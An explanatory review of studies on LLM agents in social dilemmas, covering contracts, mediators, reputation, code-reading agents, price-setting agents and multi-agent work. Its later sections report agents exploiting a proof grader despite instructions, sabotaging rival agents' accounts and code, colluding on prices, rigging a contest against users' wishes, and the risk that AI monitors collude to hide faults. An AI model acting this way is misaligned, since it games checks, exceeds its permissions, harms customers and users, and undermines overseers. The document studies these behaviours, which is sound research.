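A payment contract sets how many points one player must transfer to another for each move. These transfers create no new points. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract requiring any player that defects to give the other 2 points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Agent defects | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

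Cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the partner does, so it strictly dominates. Without the payment, defecting would gain a player 1 point, so any payment larger than that has the same effect. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything.

This payment goes to the injured player, unlike the fines in the public goods experiments, so that player has no reason to leave enforcement to others. But someone still has to run the system that makes the defector pay.

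Tewolde and colleagues had the agents propose contracts and vote on them, as with mediators. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as free riding, whatever the others did.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues' version of the folk theorem covers mediation and contracts as well as repetition and reputation. Under all four, the threat of returning to mutual defection can sustain full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ. Reputation further requires a record that includes the dealings of a partner's earlier partners.

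Universal defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all four arrangements. For example, an agent whose partner will reject every contract gains nothing by signing one. The guarantee is also weaker for repetition and reputation as the agents played them, because they saw only the last three rounds, and for such limited histories Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium.

### Contracts did best on average

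To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues put average welfare on a scale where 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The first column of figures gives their overall averages, and the other columns give the payoffs they report for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
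|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Payment contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

How the arrangements rank depends on the game. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game but much worse in the public goods game, where contracts have the advantage of penalizing only the free rider.

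In the trust game, the two players' points add up to 20 if the investor invests, whether or not the partner shares, and to 8 if the investor doesn't. A high score therefore shows that investors invested, but not whether their partners exploited them.

Contracts can also divide the points unevenly, which averages don't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when all contribute. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, although its result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

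Weaker models account for much of mediation's lower average. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with a mediator, while Gemini with reasoning scored 0.87. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best move but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts require less reasoning at the final step because a good one makes cooperating the better move whatever the partner does.

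### Why a longer record didn't help

Under the reputation arrangement, agents changed partners every round. The short record listed the results of a new partner's last three games. The longer record added the earlier games of the players that partner had met, and of those players' own partners. The extra history should have helped agents recognise a justified defection, but average welfare was lower with the longer record in all four games.

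Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly. Their longer record is a nested list in which each game branches into several others, so the reason for a defection may be several levels down. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where the record was a single chain of gifts, a longer record helped groups of Claude agents. The record's format may therefore matter as much as its length.

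It is less certain that the longer record did harm, because the trust game accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between the two averages. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of history length and δ in the prisoner's dilemma, and the longer record did better in two of them.

Under the reputation arrangement, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous game. Punishing a defector can damage the punisher's own record, as it can under image scoring, so one defection can set off others throughout the group unless agents check why each one happened. The high defection rates suggest that agents rarely checked.

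Agents did not reward good conduct much either. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This may be because cooperation faded over time, since agents without a record appear at the start of play. If the record itself caused the difference, every agent would have a reason to shed its record by changing its name.

Fading cooperation might also explain why agents in the prisoner's dilemma with the short record averaged 1.54 points a round when δ was 0.7 and only 1.32 when it was 0.9, even though a higher δ should make a good reputation more valuable. The score gives early rounds more weight when δ is low, so if cooperation fades, a lower δ raises the score even if agents behave the same way.

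### Selection for high payoffs

People who use AI agents may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types that earn more than average become more common and types that earn less become rarer. They gave the six models equal shares of a population and updated the shares 1,000 times. At each step, they multiplied each model's share by

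e^(0.1 × payoff)

and then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. The payoff is what the model would earn on average against the current population, so it changes as the mix of models changes.

A population with two types shows why selection can help or destroy cooperation. Suppose a share *x* of agents are cooperative and the rest always defect, refusing any mediator or contract. They play the prisoner's dilemma with the mediator and contract described above, and δ is 0.8 under repetition.

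| Arrangement | What the cooperative type does | Its payoff | Defector's payoff | Cooperative type spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always cooperates | 2*x* | 1 + 2*x* | Never |
| Repetition | Plays grim trigger | 4 + 6*x* | 5 + 2*x* | *x* is above ¼ |
| Mediation | Delegates | 1 + *x* | 1 | *x* is above 0 |
| Contract | Signs, and cooperates if the partner signs too | 1 + *x* | 1 | *x* is above 0 |

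With no arrangement, a defector earns one point more than a cooperator in any population. Under the three arrangements, if there are enough cooperative agents, they earn more from one another than they lose to defectors. Repetition needs a larger starting group because a grim-trigger player loses a point to each defector before it starts to retaliate.

The simulations followed this pattern. Average welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and to almost 1 under both mediation and contracts. Without any arrangement, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because partners change every round in that setting and there is no separate payoff for each pair of models.

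High early earnings didn't guarantee survival. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen earned the second most in the original population but finished second from last, because its earnings fell as the mix of partners changed.

This kind of selection changes only how common each model is. The models don't learn, and no one introduces a new model built to exploit the others. The outcome also depends on the starting population. In the two-type example, grim-trigger players die out under repetition if they start at less than a quarter of the population.

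### How firm is the ranking?

Enforcement in CoopEval took no effort and never failed. The program collected every payment, and no mediator departed from its plan. Outside a simulation, somebody has to observe what each side did and penalize defectors, while repetition needs only a partner that remembers earlier rounds. The comparison therefore shows what contracts and mediators can achieve once enforcement exists, but not whether they would be worth the effort of enforcing them.

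The instruction to maximise points probably lowered cooperation in the baseline, as a similar sentence did in Pal and colleagues' repeated games. But most of the models they tested defected in single-round games even without that sentence, so the instruction is unlikely to explain the whole result. The instruction also suits the study's purpose of finding arrangements that work for agents with selfish goals.

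Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and arrangement three times, which is too few to say much about a particular pair of models in a particular game. The averages draw on more than 50,000 decisions but cover only four games, and the score for repetition ranged from 0.33 to 0.89 across them. A different set of games could easily reverse the ranking of repetition and mediation, but it would be much less likely to remove the large advantage that repetition, mediation and contracts each had over no arrangement in every game.

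### Contracts in a longer game

In CoopEval, agents signed a contract and then made one move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a longer game in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and apart from two green chips, one agent starts with only red chips and the other with only blue. An agent gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing if it doesn't.

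Without a contract, agents could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing enforced those promises. On average, they failed to pay 32% of the time, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In some of these cases, agents may have lacked the chips to pay rather than decided to cheat.

Wyse and colleagues then let agents negotiate contracts before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into code that listed who would pay for which square. The game made these payments automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. With these contracts, the agents' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

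A second version left the contract as ordinary conversation, and the other model decided at each turn whether the conversation covered a proposed step. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these conversational contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with code contracts.

The conversational contracts weren't noticeably worse than the code contracts. Both covered about 1.3 squares per agent, fewer than the two each agent needed, so agents still had to make more deals during play. Agents with conversational contracts proposed fewer than half as many deals as those with code contracts, and when they rejected a deal, they nearly always cited the existing contract. An enforceable agreement can do harm if agents treat it as complete when it isn't.

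On boards where only one agent needed help, the code contracts raised that agent's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's reward. A purely self-interested agent should have demanded something in return for its help. Wyse and colleagues think the models failed to spot such opportunities and settled for balanced deals, so some of this cooperation may reflect poor bargaining. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, and all but one of the six played each board only once per type of contract.

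### Agents that read one another's code

An agent might not need a contract if it can see in advance how its partner will decide. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that seeing the other player's program can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2 points. A player that submits any other program gets at most 1 point, because the other program defects, so neither player gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

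Such a program defects against a partner whose code differs from its own by a single character. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a more flexible program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its partner will cooperate with it. Against a copy of itself this looks circular, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this by showing that if a system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Here, a proof that the programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate, so the condition holds. With a high enough length limit, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

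Mutual defection remains an equilibrium here, because a player can do no better than defect against a program that always defects regardless of its opponent's code.

Language models can now write and read programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models read the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

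Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs that could read their opponents' code. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. After each ten-round match, the agents could study their opponent's program and rewrite their own.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, replicator dynamics could lead to a population of agents told not to deceive or to one of agents told to deceive, while in the Coin Game the plain payoff maximisers took over. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, so reciprocity may explain more of the cooperation in that game than code reading does. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it varied the agents' goals but not their access to code.

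Reading a partner's program helps an agent only if that program is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the partner but acts differently, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. This is a practical problem for language models, whose behaviour doesn't follow from a short readable program. A partner may know only which company made the model, or how the model behaved in some tests, and the model could behave differently outside those tests.

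Duclaux and colleagues report that, in experiments, hand-written programs cooperated more when given more information about each other. They regard this as partly a danger, because some safety methods have one AI system check another's work, and two systems that can predict each other well could agree to hide each other's faults. A designer who relies on such checks would want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

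## Do the same patterns appear when agents work or trade together?

In CoopEval, every agent saw a list of moves and the points that each combination would earn. An agent that sets prices for a shop or edits a company's software has no such list, and nobody tells it that it faces a social dilemma. Pricing is the closer of these two jobs to a repeated game, because economists can calculate both the price that competing firms should reach and the price that a cartel would choose.

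### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) puts language models into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their Q-learning programs. Two agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. They see both agents' recent prices and their own sales and profits, and they write plans for their next turn. They can't send messages and don't know how demand depends on price. They are told to maximise long-run profit, and their instructions don't mention collusion or retaliation.

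The table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices usually sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Both firms under one monopolist | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-4 agents charged even more when their prompt told them not to undermine profitability. Their profits came close to a monopolist's, although some agents lost some profit by pricing above the monopoly level.

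In theory, agents that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high. But telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made no visible difference to prices, and its plans mentioned price wars more often. The instruction didn't specify how strong the preference should be, so this is a weak test of the theory.

When GPT-4 agents with the two different prompts competed, the one told about lower prices charged less and earned more. The other kept its price high anyway, much as Llama kept ordering cheap meals among Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma.

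### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues offer evidence that agents keep prices up to avoid retaliation. They reset the market to an earlier period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered its price by about the same amount. Written plans therefore affect prices, but an agent may try to avoid a price war even if its rival would never start one.

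Fish and colleagues also saw a sign of reward and punishment in the prices. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period.

Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that an ordinary competitor also follows part of a rival's price cut, because the cut lowers its own most profitable price. In this market, it would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price 2.9 to 4.4 cents. The estimates from Fish and colleagues imply a smaller eventual response of about 2 cents, even if the rival's cut were permanent. Agents might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the small movements in that data, but the correlation can't show whether they do. Tran and Yu found a similar correlation in a model told to consider only the current period, which had no reason to punish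 anyone.

They therefore used a more direct test, similar to the one Calvano and colleagues ran on their programs. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next prices in the copy and the original. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, matching it in full, whereas an agent maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the effect on the price-cutter's profit varied too much to show whether the cut was profitable.

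GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. An agent's plans are evidently a poor guide to what it does after a price cut.

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model against two kinds of partner. The model learned to keep prices high when its partner copied its last price, and to match price cuts when its partner often undercut it. When each trained version met its own copy, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit and charged about twice their costs, so their prices alone would not have shown which pair was which.

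A forced 10% price cut had different effects in the two pairs. In the pair trained against the copying partner, the rival didn't respond, and the agent that cut its price gained 39% of one period's competitive profit. In the pair trained against the undercutting partner, the rival matched the cut, and the agent that made it lost 18%. So an agent can learn not to provoke a retaliator without learning to retaliate. Learning to retaliate was also unreliable, because copies of the trained agent punished price cuts enough to deter them in only four of nine training runs.

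### What agents see and whom they meet

The same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a company sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller, so undercutting should be especially tempting. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period could still keep prices high when they competed against copies of themselves. Other agents saw a summary and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 or 50 periods. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

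A new partner largely restored competition among Calvano and colleagues' programs, but it doesn't necessarily do so among language models. In pilot runs with GPT-6-Luna, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found cartel-like prices in three of five markets. New firms then ended the collusion by charging customers even more, opening above the monopoly price and near a ceiling mentioned in their prompt. Differences between models may not help customers much, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes markets in which a larger model leads on price and a smaller one follows. It also finds that a plain instruction not to collude, which no Q-learner could have understood, can affect prices.

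The agents discussed so far communicated only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, in which those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, agents matched one another's prices to the cent on a public list.

Matching prices could come from imitation rather than from a cartel backed by threats. In an auction market in *Sticky Collusion*, all five sellers asked the same price, and sellers whose memory the researchers had wiped copied prices from the public record. Each seller had only one item to sell per round, so undercutting the others would have gained it nothing.

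### Cheating and complaint among 100 mathematics agents

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The researchers weren't studying cheating. The agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They could post on a public board, message one another directly and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

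In the first hour, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and less than half an hour later the grader had accepted answers to all 34 remaining problems. The method spread through the library, where agents looking for useful techniques found the false proofs. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that agents also shared it in direct messages.

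Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, five refused at first and then joined in, and 62 never noticed what was happening. Each problem went permanently to the first agent with an accepted answer, so every false proof that was accepted left fewer problems for the honest agents. The five late cheaters resemble contributors in a public goods game who stop contributing once they see free riders do well. One of them correctly reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

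The other 24 agents objected, although nobody had asked them to police the group. Some checked the suspicious proofs and warned others. Some declared a boycott, and some demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. One tested the flaw, declined to use it, reported it and left. The agents sent complaints through a feedback system that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. According to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*, the agents had no power to moderate the group, so they couldn't remove the false proofs themselves.

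The demand to cancel credit was an attempt at sanctioning, but only the organisers could have carried it out. The boycott had the opposite effect from a fine, because an agent that stopped submitting proofs gave up its own chance of credit and left more problems for the cheaters.

The warnings gave the cheaters a bad reputation, but that hurts an agent only if it needs something from those who hear about it. Unlike recipients in the donor game, the cheaters got their credit from a grader that ignored reputations. The other agents could only complain, and those that did lost time doing so.

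The experiment therefore can't show whether these agents would have accepted a loss to punish effectively, as some models did in public goods games. At least one agent guessed that the organisers were testing whether it would cheat, so the objectors may also have behaved well because they thought they were being tested, a motive that wouldn't carry over to ordinary work. Still, The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in separate runs.

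According to *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express, DeepMind's researchers recommend penalties that grow with repeated offences and rules that agents help to choose. They advise against cutting off communication because the channels that spread the cheat also let agents discover it, and agents without permitted channels may build hidden ones.

### Incompatible orders on one software project

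Anthropic's study also put three copies of the same Claude model in direct conflict by ordering each to rewrite one Python program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. Each had mistaken another agent's ordinary work for an attack and retaliated, which gave the others a real attack to respond to. This happened even though none had broken a promise or set out to exploit anyone. An accidental defection can set off a similar cycle between tit-for-tat players.

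Anthropic counted a conflict among three agents as settled by force if one locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models usually settled the conflict within two hours.

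In many of the successful truces, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a human to decide. Unlike Cicero, which only apologized, these agents also undid some of the damage. The explanation may have mattered most, because agents that had believed the others were hostile learned that they just had different orders.

Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and in some runs they later restored access and made peace, so the 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 avoided force. Locking others out and then making peace is closer to Diplomacy than to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the winner can choose to restore a locked-out agent's access.

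In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem fair to the others but favour its own language. It won, and the losers kept to the agreement without outside enforcement, abandoning what their users had asked for. Cooperation between agents can therefore work against the people they serve. Dawn Song, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), warns that a model assigned to monitor another might protect it instead of reporting its failures.

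The three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another's explanations. Truces could be harder to reach between models from different companies, given how differently Llama, Claude and GPT treated announcements in the Diner's Dilemma.

### What the games leave out

GPT-5.2 has been studied in both games and markets, and its behavior in the games was a poor guide to its prices. It kept prices well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' market and matched a price cut in Tran and Yu's, whereas its broken promises in the five-player Diner's Dilemma suggested it would undercut its rival whenever it could. CoopEval's results for repeated play between two agents fit the market results better, because the prospect of meeting again greatly increased cooperation. The number of partners may matter more than whether the task looks like a game,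 but the studies also differ in their prompts and in what the agents could remember.

Defection is also harder to recognise outside a game. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an agent that acknowledged a partner's warning about conflicting changes but overwrote the partner's code anyway. The researchers blamed confusion about where and how to edit the program, not selfishness. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity asked for access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This has the structure of a social dilemma, but the agents may not have foreseen what would happen if they all did the same thing.

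Agents setting prices must learn their payoffs from experience, and they do so imperfectly. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount in the market by ten, which should change nothing, the price level shifted in six of seven set-ups. A high price may come from such a mistake. A low price may be an experiment, since Fish and colleagues told their agents to explore, so an agent that punishes every price cut will sometimes punish exploration.

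In the games, agents are also told that they have a partner. Fish and colleagues didn't tell their agents that the competitor was a program, and Anthropic's agents had to infer from damaged files that anyone else was there. Agents built on the same model often act alike. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. This similarity should help in the prisoner's dilemma, because two agents that always make the same move do better by cooperating. In Anthropic's repeated version with messages, however, the agents all defected at the same time, and their rewards collapsed.

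Finally, work is not divided into rounds that give each side a turn to respond. The mathematics agents could take a problem at any moment. One that cheated late saw that the problems were running out and wrote that it needed to "accelerate my cheating speed". This looks like last-round defection, except that the cheating also brought the end closer. An experimenter can fix the continuation probability δ, but on a shared project δ depends partly on what the agents do to one another.
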